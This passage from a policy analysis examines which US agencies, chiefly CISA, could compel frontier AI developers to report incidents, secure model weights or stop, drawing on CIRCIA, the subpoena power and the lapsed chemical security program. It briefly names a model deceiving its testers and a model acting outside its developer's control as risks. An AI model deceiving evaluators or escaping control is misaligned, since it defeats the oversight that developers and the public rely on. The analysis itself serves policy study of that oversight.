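Designating AI as a sector would probably change reporting duties under CIRCIA less than Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests. The group says that designation would subject the sector to the law's reporting requirements, but those depend on a CISA rule that was still unfinished in September 2026 (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). The 2024 draft would cover companies above a certain size in any sector, and the Congressional Research Service notes that each company would be expected to identify the sector closest to its business. A large developer would therefore have trouble claiming that it did not belong to any sector, even without a new one for AI.

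Designation could also create a new dispute over which companies CIRCIA's reporting requirements cover. CIRCIA applies to companies in a sector "as defined in" President Obama's 2013 directive, which did not list AI as a sector. The 2021 provision on designating sectors refers to that directive and "any successor", but CIRCIA's definition has no such phrase. A company could argue that it belonged only to the new sector and that CIRCIA therefore did not cover it. CISA's best answer might be that the company also belonged to the information technology sector.

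The President's existing powers over AI companies do not depend on the list of sectors either. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to order the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Neither action required a change to the list.

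A designation could have more effect if lawmakers built on it. In March 2020, CISA published advisory guidelines on which infrastructure workers should keep working during the pandemic. Some states gave the guidelines legal force by writing them into their closure orders. Congress or a state could likewise impose duties on every company in a designated AI sector, and the wording of the designation would then help determine which companies had to comply.

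## What sector risk management agencies can require

Frontier AI developers most plausibly belong to the information technology sector, whose sector risk management agency is CISA. Congress has given every such agency duties, but they are all duties to help. Any power to give orders comes from another statute, usually one written for a single industry, as with reactor licensing. A regulator can use such a statute to restrict how a bank or a power company uses AI, but the restrictions rarely bind the company that built the model.

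### The duties Congress assigned

Until 2021, the lead agencies' duties rested mainly on President Obama's 2013 directive. Congress then wrote them into the defense authorization act for that fiscal year, and they now appear in section 665d of title 6 of the U.S. Code. Each agency must:

1. Support risk management in its sector, by running programs that help owners and operators reduce risks and by "recommending security measures".
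2. Assess the sector's physical and cyber risks and rank them.
3. Coordinate, by serving as the sector's everyday federal contact and chairing its council of government agencies.
4. Help companies and federal agencies share information about threats.
5. Support the response to security incidents.
6. Contribute to emergency planning and exercises.

The word "shall" in this section applies to the agencies, so no company has to answer an agency's questions, join its exercises or adopt the measures it recommends. The section also tells each agency to use its expertise and its "authorities under applicable law". That directs an agency that already regulates to use those powers for the sector's security, but it gives no new power to an agency that has none. Congress also told the lead agencies to coordinate with "independent regulatory agencies", which suggests that it saw regulation as largely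 the job of others.

Officials for 11 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that voluntary participation made their duties harder to carry out, partly because they struggled to collect information and keep up with events in the sector. For its report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), GAO had sent the same written questions to all nine lead agencies. GAO noted that some lead agencies can demand certain information as regulators, but companies in those sectors can still decline to take part in the lead agency's other work.

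Officials for 13 sectors also planned to ask for more resources, and some described the work as a side duty because it had no dedicated funding. Officials for 10 sectors were waiting for guidance from CISA before carrying out some of their new duties. GAO recommended that CISA set deadlines for its guidance and other support, but CISA had not done so when it reported back in April 2025. CISA told GAO that the administration had paused implementation of NSM-22 during its policy review, and gave March 31, 2027 as its estimated completion date. Agencies may therefore not be doing much of the work that NSM-22 calls for.

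### What the agencies learned about AI

The duty to assess risk has been applied to AI on a large scale once. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI gave the lead agencies 90 days to evaluate the risks of using AI in their sectors and required them to repeat the evaluation every year. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each sector and one for election infrastructure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked all 17 against six activities drawn from federal guidance on risk assessment. The table gives GAO's counts.

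| Activity | Fully done | Partly done | Not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risk | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

The agencies could describe how their sectors used AI and list some precautions, but did not work out which dangers mattered most. Only one assessment estimated how likely any harm was. Without such estimates, an agency would have trouble deciding which risks to regulate or defending a rule in court.

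The instructions were partly at fault, because DHS's template did not ask for likelihood and most agencies said they had followed it. They also blamed the 90-day deadline and the shortage of data on a quickly changing technology.

Better assessments would still have covered little about frontier AI developers, because the order called for assessments of AI use in critical infrastructure. CISA's guidance divided the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure, and failures in the design or implementation of AI. Misuse of a frontier model fits the first category, but the theft of weights from a developer does not fit easily into any of them. One assessment proposed "kill-switch mechanisms" for compromised AI systems. These would presumably let a plant or network operator disconnect its own system, but the developer's model would keep running for everyone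 else. GAO did not say which sectors its findings came from, so outsiders cannot tell how well CISA assessed the information technology sector.

GAO recommended that DHS quickly fix its guidance and template and share them with every lead agency. DHS had already issued a better template in August 2024, asking agencies to match precautions to specific uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings, but the template still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS agreed with the recommendation and promised the remaining guidance by March 31, 2025.

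President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the month the second round of assessments was due. It is unclear how many agencies completed that round. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, according to GAO, and DHS had moved its estimated completion date to March 31, 2027, two years later than it first promised. The general duty to assess sector risk survives because it is in a statute, but the statute does not mention AI or set a deadline.

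### Which lead agencies have a regulator behind them

The powers available to the lead agencies differ greatly. The table groups the main examples by who can give a company binding orders about safety or security.

| Who can give orders | Examples | Source of the power |
|---|---|---|
| The lead department, or an agency inside it | Environmental Protection Agency (water); Health and Human Services (health care); Homeland Security and Transportation (transportation) | Safe Drinking Water Act; Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act; transportation statutes, including those behind TSA's emergency orders |
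| Mostly a separate regulator | Energy (electricity); Treasury (banking); Homeland Security (nuclear power and communications) | Federal Power Act; banking statutes; Atomic Energy Act; Communications Act |
| The lead department, as a customer | Defense (defense industrial base) | Contracts |
| No general security regulator | Homeland Security (information technology, commercial facilities and critical manufacturing) | None |

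An agency can lead a sector without having the power to regulate it. DHS leads the chemical sector, and until the chemical security program lapsed in 2023, it could also require high-risk plants to submit security plans, inspect them and fine owners who did not comply. It has lost those powers but remains the lead agency. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) records that GAO closed a recommendation about the program as no longer valid.

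If intruders knock out a large bank's payment systems, a rule that federal banking agencies adopted in 2021 requires the bank to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. Examiners can inspect the bank's records, and the regulator can order it to fix its security, fine it or, in an extreme case, begin proceedings to end its deposit insurance. The Treasury is the lead agency for the banking sector, but it does not need to compel the bank, because the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a bureau within the Treasury) can do so under banking law.

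If a thief copies the weights of a frontier model, CISA, as lead agency for information technology, can offer the developer help, ask what happened and recommend better security. If the developer declines, CISA has no sector regulator to turn to. The FBI can investigate the thief, but a criminal investigation does not require the developer to encrypt its weights or limit who can copy them.

### The attempt to read cybersecurity into water inspections

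An agency that regulates its sector might try to cover a new danger by reinterpreting its existing rules. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which is both the lead agency and the regulator for drinking water, tried this with cybersecurity in 2023.

States periodically inspect public water systems through sanitary surveys, which federal rules define as reviews of a system's water source, facilities, equipment, operation and maintenance to check that they are adequate for supplying safe water. On March 3, 2023, EPA issued a memorandum interpreting these rules. EPA reasoned that many water systems now depend on operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and chemical dosing, and that this technology is part of their equipment and operation. A survey that ignored its cybersecurity would therefore be incomplete. States had to examine this cybersecurity during surveys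 or through an equivalent process, and to treat serious weaknesses as deficiencies that the water system had to correct.

This was a reasonable reading of the words, since an attacker who changes the dose of a chemical can make water unsafe just as a broken pump can. But sanitary surveys had not focused heavily on cybersecurity before, the law firm Wiley observed in *State Lawsuit Over New Cyber Rule Tees Up Legality of Federal Policy*. EPA presented the change as an explanation of existing law, which let it skip the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires.

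The attorneys general of Iowa, Arkansas and Missouri petitioned the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit on April 17 to set the memorandum aside. In ASDWA's *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023), an account by the association of state drinking water officials, Iowa's attorney general complained that it would raise water bills in small towns. Two industry groups, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined the case. Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Cybersecurity Rule Challenged by States and Water Systems Associations* (2023) summarizes the briefs that both sets of challengers filed in July. Their main arguments were:

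- The memorandum created new legal duties, although EPA called it an interpretation, and it changed the required scope of surveys without going through the process for amending a regulation.
- Congress had already dealt with cybersecurity in water systems and had limited its requirements to larger ones. The associations said it wanted small systems to get assistance, not regulation.
- State inspectors lacked the expertise to judge cybersecurity, and a survey every three to five years was too slow to catch new threats.
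- State public records laws might expose details of a system's weaknesses.

The second argument was probably the most dangerous for EPA. A 2018 law requires community water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to their electronic systems. If the older rules on surveys already covered cybersecurity at every public water system, it is hard to see why Congress would have limited the 2018 requirement to these systems. EPA could answer that the 2018 law requires utilities to assess themselves and does not limit state inspections, so both could apply.

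On July 12 the court paused the memorandum at the request of the two associations, according to ASDWA's *EPA’s Cybersecurity Approach on Pause Following Court Order* (2023). This was a bad sign for EPA, because courts usually grant such a stay only to challengers who have a good chance of winning. EPA withdrew the memorandum on October 11. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, its assistant administrator for water, Fox (2023), cited the litigation and encouraged states to review cybersecurity voluntarily. The challengers then moved to dismiss their cases, according to Regulatory Oversight's *EPA Withdraws Cybersecurity Rule for Public Water Systems* (2023), and the court never decided who was right. As of March 2026, EPA's *Cybersecurity in Sanitary Surveys* web page still described the memorandum as withdrawn.

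The withdrawal of one memorandum doesn't mean that every similar attempt would fail. EPA might have done better with a formal regulation, which would have addressed one of the objections in AWWA (2023), the lack of proper public engagement. Courts have also accepted some broad readings of existing statutes. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission treat a hotel chain's poor data security as an unfair business practice under an act from 1914. But Congress wrote that act in broad terms to cover many kinds of business, while the rules on sanitary surveys deal with one kind of inspection.

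Even so, the case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to regulate frontier AI this way. EPA started with a statute about drinking water, an existing inspection program and a danger closely tied to the purpose of both. CISA has no comparable rules for information technology companies to reinterpret. The law has also become less favorable to agencies since 2023. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency's reading just because the text is ambiguous. An agency that claimed authority over AI training under an old infrastructure statute would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one.

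If another agency claimed that an older statute let it demand much broader reports from AI developers than CIRCIA does, a developer could also make a version of the argument about the 2018 water law, citing CIRCIA as evidence that Congress thought new legislation was necessary.

### Why rules on using AI stop at the user

Regulators can much more easily use their powers on companies they already regulate. A banking agency can tell a bank not to make lending decisions with a model the bank cannot explain or test. It does not need a statute that mentions AI, because it can already stop unsafe banking practices. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks to validate the quantitative models they relied on, including models bought from vendors. EPA could adopt a regulation on AI systems that control water treatment, and the Nuclear Regulatory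 Commission can decide what software a reactor operator may connect to its safety systems.

The duty in each case falls on the user. If a regulator told a bank to stop using a frontier model, the bank would have to obey, but the developer could go on training the model and selling it to other customers. A regulated customer can ask the developer for contract terms such as prompt notice of security incidents or the right to audit. A developer that wanted the business might agree, but it could also refuse and lose the sale.

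The Federal Power Act allows mandatory reliability standards for the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid. When the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered a standard on supply chain security in 2016, it specified that the standard should not directly impose obligations on suppliers. The resulting standard requires utilities to plan for how vendors will notify them of incidents, but it does not cover whether vendors keep to their contracts. An AI developer that built its own large power plant could become subject to the grid standards, but they would apply to the plant and not to the models trained with its electricity.

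There are some exceptions, and an official should check them before giving up on this route:

- **Services to banks.** The Bank Service Company Act lets federal banking agencies regulate and examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, such as bookkeeping, as if the bank performed them itself. A developer whose model did this work under contract could come within their reach. The 2021 incident rule also requires companies that provide such services to notify their bank customers of an incident likely to cause a serious disruption lasting four hours or more. The theft of weights would not trigger this duty if the service kept running.
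- **Medical products.** The Food and Drug Administration, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, must review many kinds of software intended to diagnose or treat disease before a company can market them. A developer that sold a model for reading X-rays could therefore face compulsory testing before release. But the duty depends on the product's intended use, so it would not generally apply to the same developer's general-purpose chatbot, and the review would not measure how far a model helps with cyberattacks.

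A developer can avoid both exceptions by not entering those markets. CISA therefore cannot use its lead role to impose any of the four requirements on an unwilling developer, and the exceptions allow only narrow versions of incident reporting, security checks and testing. They do not provide for an order to stop. If several regulators told banks, hospitals and utilities to drop a model at the same time, the developer might lose enough revenue to reconsider its release, but it would have no legal duty to withdraw the model or halt a training run.

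## What CISA can compel from a private company

CISA's role as lead agency for the information technology sector gives it no power over AI developers, and nearly all of its other functions under the Homeland Security Act involve offering help. Its only general power over private companies is a narrow subpoena for finding the owners of vulnerable equipment, though CIRCIA will add reporting duties once CISA finishes its rule. Until July 2023, CISA also regulated about 3,200 chemical sites, with powers much closer to those a regulator of frontier AI would need.

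### Help on request

Much of CISA's cybersecurity work is based on section 659 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (*National cybersecurity and communications integration center*). The table lists the section's main provisions for private companies.

| What CISA may do | Does it need the company's consent? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Give technical help and respond to incidents | Yes, it acts "upon request" | Nothing |
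| Set up a regular exchange of threat information | Yes | Keep to any agreement it signs |
| Recommend security measures and publish ways to reduce a vulnerability | No | Nothing |
| Look for vulnerabilities related to critical infrastructure | No | Nothing |
| Subpoena the identity of a vulnerable system's owner | No | Hand over a few facts about a customer |

Even after a company asks for help, CISA needs the company's approval to add private specialists to the team it sends. CISA can also refuse a request, because the section leaves assistance to the director's "sole and unreviewable discretion".

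CISA needs no one's permission to study threats, look for weaknesses visible from the internet, or publish warnings. If it learned of a flaw that let outsiders reach a developer's servers, it could tell the developer's customers how to protect themselves, and the publicity might push the developer to fix the flaw. But the section gives CISA no right to access the servers or order the developer to fix them.

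Congress has twice ruled out a broader reading. When it created the center in December 2014, it said the act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority to regulate the cybersecurity of private critical infrastructure. When it added the subpoena power in January 2021, it said the new act gave no federal agency any new authority of this kind, and that no private entity had to "implement any measure or recommendation suggested by the Director". These clauses limit only the acts that contain them, so they don't affect powers under other statutes. For example, on the day it created the center, Congress also enacted a separate law that let the department inspect, fine and close chemical plants.

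### How the subpoena works

The subpoena solves a specific problem. CISA's analysts sometimes find an exposed device on the internet, such as a controller for the pumps at a water plant, and can see only its numerical address. The internet provider knows which customer uses that address. However, federal privacy law generally forbids providers to give the government customer information without legal process. CISA's *Subpoena Process* web page and its internal directive, *Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Function* (2023), describe the procedure:

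1. An analyst finds a specific vulnerability in a system connected to the internet. CISA must have reason to believe that it relates to critical infrastructure and affects equipment of a kind used for industrial, commercial, scientific or governmental work. CISA must also be unable to identify the owner. Home computers and other personal devices do not count.
2. CISA assesses the risk, and its lawyers and privacy staff review the request.
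3. CISA consults the Justice Department, including the FBI, to avoid disturbing a criminal investigation.
4. An official signs the subpoena with a digital signature, without which it is invalid, and CISA serves it, typically on the internet provider.
5. The provider hands over the customer's name, address, length and type of service, and telephone or subscriber number, which can include a network address. One subpoena can cover at most 20 devices.
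6. Within seven days of receiving the information, CISA tells the owner about the subpoena and the vulnerability, and explains that any response is voluntary.

If a provider refuses, CISA cannot fine it, but the director can ask the Attorney General to seek enforcement in federal court. A provider that then defied the court's order would risk punishment for contempt. The owner of the vulnerable device faces no such risk, because Congress specified that CISA's procedures may not require owners to take any action after a warning.

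CyberScoop reported that CISA issued its first two subpoenas in the spring of 2021. The agency issued 47 that year, according to its *Privacy Review of Administrative Subpoenas* (2022), and 122 in 2022. CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) reports that the 122 subpoenas covered 544 devices. The answers led CISA to 162 infrastructure owners with 374 of the devices. Another 118 either were decoys set up to attract hackers or belonged to organizations outside critical infrastructure. The remaining 52 were covered by 21 subpoenas that recipients had not answered by the end of the year. Some of those answers may simply have been late, and the review mentions no court action.

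Finding the owners was easier than getting them to act. In 2022, CISA warned 177 owners about 423 devices, including cases carried over from 2021, and 109 of the owners never replied. Later scans suggested that owners had fixed or disconnected 116 devices, or 27 percent. The true number could be higher or lower, because a device can disappear from a scan for other reasons and an owner can fix one without taking it offline. Results seem to have improved after CISA's regional staff took over contacting owners. Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure* reports that more than 690 devices were fixed through the subpoenas in 2023.

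### Whether CISA could subpoena an AI developer

CISA could lawfully subpoena an AI developer in unusual circumstances. Congress did not limit the recipients to internet providers, so a developer that hosts software for customers could receive a subpoena if a customer used that service to run a vulnerable industrial system. The developer would have to identify the customer, but would not have to provide the customer's conversations with a model or any information about the model.

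A developer could also be the unknown owner. If CISA found an exposed controller for a data center's cooling system and could not tell whose it was, it would subpoena the internet provider and then warn the developer, which could ignore the warning.

CISA cannot issue a subpoena when it already knows which company it is dealing with, as it usually would in the cases that matter most for AI risk. If a newspaper reported that someone had stolen a well-known developer's weights, CISA could not use the subpoena to find out how the thief got in. It also could not demand security logs, test results or the weights, because none of these falls within the four categories of customer information. The subpoena therefore meets none of the four requirements, including incident reporting.

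### The program that regulated chemical plants

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program began in 2007 under the Department of Homeland Security, and CISA took it over in 2018. It was the only program through which CISA regulated private sites, and it worked in stages.

The department published a list of dangerous chemicals with a threshold quantity or concentration for each. A site that met the threshold for any of them had to report it through an online survey. By mid-2023 more than 45,000 sites had done so, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Monthly Statistics*. CISA used the answers to identify high-risk sites and sort them into four tiers, with the most dangerous in Tier 1. There were 3,242 high-risk sites in June 2023, so the great majority of sites that filled in the survey had no further security duties.

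A company had to write a security plan for each high-risk site that met 18 performance standards, covering areas such as fences, access to restricted areas, background checks and cybersecurity. The standards specified results, and the company chose how to achieve them. CISA inspected the site before approving the plan, then typically returned every one to two years to check that the company was following it.

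The penalties increased in steps. Under the enforcement section of the U.S. Code (2017), the department first ordered a violator to comply and set a deadline of up to 180 days. If the company missed the deadline, the department could fine it, order it to stop operating, or do both. The fine was originally up to $25,000 a day under the Code of Federal Regulations. In a penalty fact sheet, CISA (2023) reserved closure for continuous failure to comply and "other serious violations".

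For chemical plants, CISA had a compulsory security baseline and a form of the order to stop. The baseline would pass this report's test for AI developers almost unchanged, with encryption and limits on copying instead of fences and locks. The order to stop was slower than the test's 24 hours because a company normally had time to correct its violations first. A thief with a stolen model, or a model acting outside its developer's control, could do a great deal of harm in 180 days.

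The program also required sites to check whether people with access to dangerous chemicals had terrorist ties. Companies could not do this themselves because only the government held the watchlist, so CISA ran the checks. It was continuously vetting about 500,000 people when the program ended, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). CISA spent only about $500,000 a year on the vetting. An AI developer has a similar problem with employees who can copy its weights, because a foreign intelligence service might recruit one of them and the developer cannot search the government's files.

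### How the program ended

Congress had given the program an expiration date and extended it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it by two more years. Supporters needed the consent of Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky to pass the bill quickly, but Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that he would not agree to a deal before the deadline. The authority expired on July 27. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, urged the Senate to renew it.

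After its authority over chemical sites lapsed, CISA could not require a site to file a survey, follow its plan or admit an inspector. The roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs at first but moved to ChemLock, a program of free advice that CISA had started in 2021. In *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023), Kelly Murray, who ran chemical security at CISA, wrote that ChemLock was "in no way a replacement". She noted that CISA had been making about 160 inspections a month and that more than a third had found security gaps. She also estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals in the four months since the lapse, but CISA no longer had accurate information about where such chemicals were.

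Murray wanted the program back, and her estimates rest on past rates, so they do not show that the lapse has caused any attack or theft. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had never assessed the lapse's effect on the sector's security. The watchlist checks had identified only a little over ten people with possible terrorist ties in about eight years. That may seem few for so much checking, but one such person at the wrong plant might have killed thousands. The inspection figures are better evidence that the mandate mattered, because they show gaps at sites already legally required to close them.

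CISA could find the dangerous chemical sites only because companies had to report what they held, so an AI regulator would probably need a similar duty to report large training runs or dangerous capabilities. Regular repeat inspections under the chemical program began only in March 2017, almost ten years after it started. AI inspections might start sooner because there are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical plants, but inspectors who understand model security are much harder to find than those who can check physical barriers.

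The U.S. Code section on CISA's Infrastructure Security Division still directs an official to carry out the chemical program "or any successor programs", but it does not restore the lapsed authority to do so. CISA told GAO that it had no explicit authority to bring back the old vetting program, and as of May 2026 it was exploring whether its powers as lead agency could support a substitute. In September GAO recommended a voluntary version. The Department of Homeland Security did not concur, although CISA officials had called the lack of vetting a significant risk.

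### Staff and leadership in 2026

CISA would find it hard to take on a large new task. Nearly 1,000 employees left or lost their jobs between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. In the chemical sector, where the agency once had its strongest powers, its staff fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later, and chemical companies told GAO that they had less contact with the agency about their weaknesses. In late August 2026, CISA also dropped six kinds of free cybersecurity assessment for infrastructure operators. It called them redundant, but McKay links the decision to shortages of staff and money.

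In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" and promised to fill about 600 jobs. By September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). If all of them arrived, they would replace roughly a quarter of the people who had left. The president's budget proposal for 2027 would give CISA about $2.49 billion, $386 million less than in 2025, and would require further cuts. A strategy released in October gives CISA a year to review its services (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*), so even its voluntary help may change.

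CISA has gone without a Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. President Trump's earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April after months of delay in the Senate. Federal law generally limits acting service to 210 days, but a pending nomination pauses the limit, according to a former official cited in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (Starks, 2026). So Trump's nomination of Michael LoSapio of Palantir in November probably gave Andersen more time.

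LoSapio's confirmation is uncertain. At his hearing on November 19, he promised to study the gaps left by the cuts (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*), but he avoided questions about budget, staffing and priorities (Geller, 2026, *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*). He also denied that the Capitol had come under attack on January 6, 2021. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, which would slow a vote. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which could make confirmation even harder, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*. Andersen still appeared to be in charge in early December.

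CISA keeps its legal powers despite the vacancy, and it issued its first subpoenas under an acting director. The vacancy matters more for gaining a new mandate, because a confirmed director has more influence in disputes with other departments and the White House. CISA would probably need that influence to get authority over some of the world's richest companies.

### Whether CISA should be a regulator

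Many of CISA's leaders have wanted it to remain a trusted adviser. Jen Easterly, its director under President Biden, often said the agency did not intend to become a regulator. At his hearing, LoSapio compared it to 911, which people call when they need help. A developer that had just discovered a theft of weights might call CISA within the hour if it expected only help, but the prospect of an investigation might lead it to consult its lawyers first.

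The argument for having CISA advise companies rather than regulate them is weaker when companies do not want advice. Most of the owners CISA warned in 2022 did not reply, although CISA could not punish them and had told them so. The chemical program also suggests that regulation need not destroy trust. Companies that CISA had inspected for years asked Congress to keep the inspections, partly because predictable rules helped them plan their spending. From 2021 to 2023, CISA both inspected chemical sites and offered the industry voluntary help through ChemLock.

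Although Easterly favored an adviser's role for CISA, she argued in the *Washington Post* in August 2023 for restoring the chemical program, saying that without it CISA could not ensure that sites were reducing their risks. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, DHS urge Congress to reauthorize CFATS program, highlighting chemical sector risks* (2023) summarizes her case. The two positions are compatible if CISA normally advises and mandates are reserved for catastrophic risks to people outside the company, which include most of the severe AI risks.

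That is a good argument for a mandate, but a less convincing one for giving it to CISA. The agency has experience with security plans and inspections, which would help with a baseline for protecting model weights. It has much less experience judging whether a model is safe to release, and it has lost many of the people who knew how to regulate. Congress could separate the two roles, as it has for nuclear plants, so that another agency inspects companies and CISA continues to advise them. This would protect CISA's relationships with companies, but developers would have to deal with two agencies, and Congress would have to ensure that reports to CISA reached the regulator when the public was in danger.

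## Requiring AI developers to report incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) comes closer than any other federal law to creating a general reporting duty that CISA could enforce against AI developers. It directs CISA to require companies across the critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents, and it lets the agency go to court for the information if they don't. The duty will not begin until CISA publishes a final rule, which it did not appear to have done by early December 2026. If the rule resembles the 2024 draft, a frontier AI developer would have to report the theft of its model weights but not that a model had deceived its testers.

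### How the duty would work

Section 681b of Title 6 of the U.S. Code sets out the main reporting duty. A covered company must report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and CISA may not set an earlier deadline. If the company pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours. An incident report describes the affected systems, the weaknesses the attacker exploited, the defenses in place and the kinds of information taken. The company must also preserve the relevant data and send updates until it has resolved the incident.

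CISA might learn of an unreported incident from the press or from another agency. The U.S. Code then provides four steps:

1. The director asks the company for information.
2. If the company gives no answer or an inadequate one within 72 hours, the director may issue a subpoena.
3. If the company does not comply, the director may ask the Attorney General to sue in federal court.
4. The court may punish the failure to comply as contempt.

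This subpoena power is much broader than the one CISA already uses to find the owners of vulnerable equipment. CISA could subpoena a developer it had already identified, ask how a thief got in, and seek the information it needed to "assess potential impacts to national security". For a stolen model, that might include the model's capabilities. The director may not delegate the power, so CISA would need at least a lawful acting director to use it.

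*US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, as predicting that CIRCIA will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority". The subpoena power fits that description, but CIRCIA's enforcement section sets no fine for a late report. A developer that missed the deadline but answered CISA's first request would probably suffer only embarrassment. Federal contractors risk more, because CISA can refer them to the officials who bar companies from government work.

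Congress also gave companies reasons to report on time. Governments generally may not regulate a company using information they get solely from its report, and nobody can sue the company merely for submitting the report. If the company waits for a subpoena, CISA can pass its answers to regulators and prosecutors. A future AI regulator would therefore be unable to punish a developer using information obtained solely from a CIRCIA report, unless it had expressly let developers use such reports to meet its own reporting requirements.

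### The unfinished rule

CISA published its draft incident reporting rule on April 4, 2024, and took comments until July 3, according to Covington's *CISA Proposes Rules for Critical Infrastructure Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). Congress had given the agency 18 months from publication to finish the rule. CISA missed that deadline in October 2025, and then missed its own targets of May and September 2026. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes part of the delay to scheduling problems after a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security.

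CISA held town halls on the rule in 2026. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the main problem for energy and water companies is duplication, because a utility may have to report the same incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. Pipeline operators, for example, already report incidents under a TSA order. CIRCIA lets a company file once if the other agency requires similar information on a similar schedule and has an agreement with CISA. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

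The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that such reviews often take only a few weeks, so the rule could be published at any time. But a major rule normally takes effect at least 60 days after publication, so developers almost certainly won't have to file reports under CIRCIA before 2027.

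The White House has not released the text. Many comments on the draft asked for a narrower scope, and outsiders do not know how far CISA agreed. The rest of this analysis uses the 2024 draft.

### Whether the draft covers a frontier AI developer

CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) would apply to companies in a critical infrastructure sector that exceed a size threshold or meet an industry-specific criterion. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks told Poireault that it would cover about 316,000 organizations.

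CISA bases its view of who belongs to each sector on the official sector plans, so a frontier AI developer would almost certainly fall in the information technology sector. The draft says that the "overwhelming majority" of organizations belong to at least one sector. It lists law firms, advertising firms and think tanks among those that generally do not.

King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* explains that the size threshold is the Small Business Administration's limit for a small business, which is based on either employees or annual revenue, depending on the industry. For software businesses, the limits are in the tens of millions of dollars a year, far below the revenue of the leading AI developers. But neither measure is a good indicator of how dangerous a company's models are. A new laboratory with a few dozen researchers,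 no product and ample investor funding could train a powerful model on rented computers and still count as a small business.

Such a laboratory might also escape the industry criteria, although most established developers would meet at least one of them whatever their size:

- The company knowingly provides software or other information technology to the federal government.
- It sells software with components that run with elevated privileges, or that have direct access to computing or network resources. A coding agent that can execute commands on a customer's computer plausibly fits.
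- It is a defense contractor that must already report cyber incidents to the Defense Department.

Federal contractors may soon have a separate duty to report breaches involving sensitive federal information within 72 hours, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*. The forthcoming rules might not cover the theft of model weights if no government data was exposed.

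Several commenters wanted the rule to cover only critical infrastructure itself, or a part of it. CISA rejected this in 2024, saying that Congress had used a broader phrase, "an entity in a critical infrastructure sector", and that the agency needed many reports to spot trends. For AI, this narrower scope would be the most important change to look for in the final rule, because a developer could then argue that its models do not meet the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure and that it therefore owes no reports.

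### What counts as a serious incident

CISA defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. A company has to report only a "substantial" one, which must lead to at least one of four results:

1. A substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's systems.
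2. A serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations.
3. A disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services.
4. Unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, another outside service provider or the supply chain.

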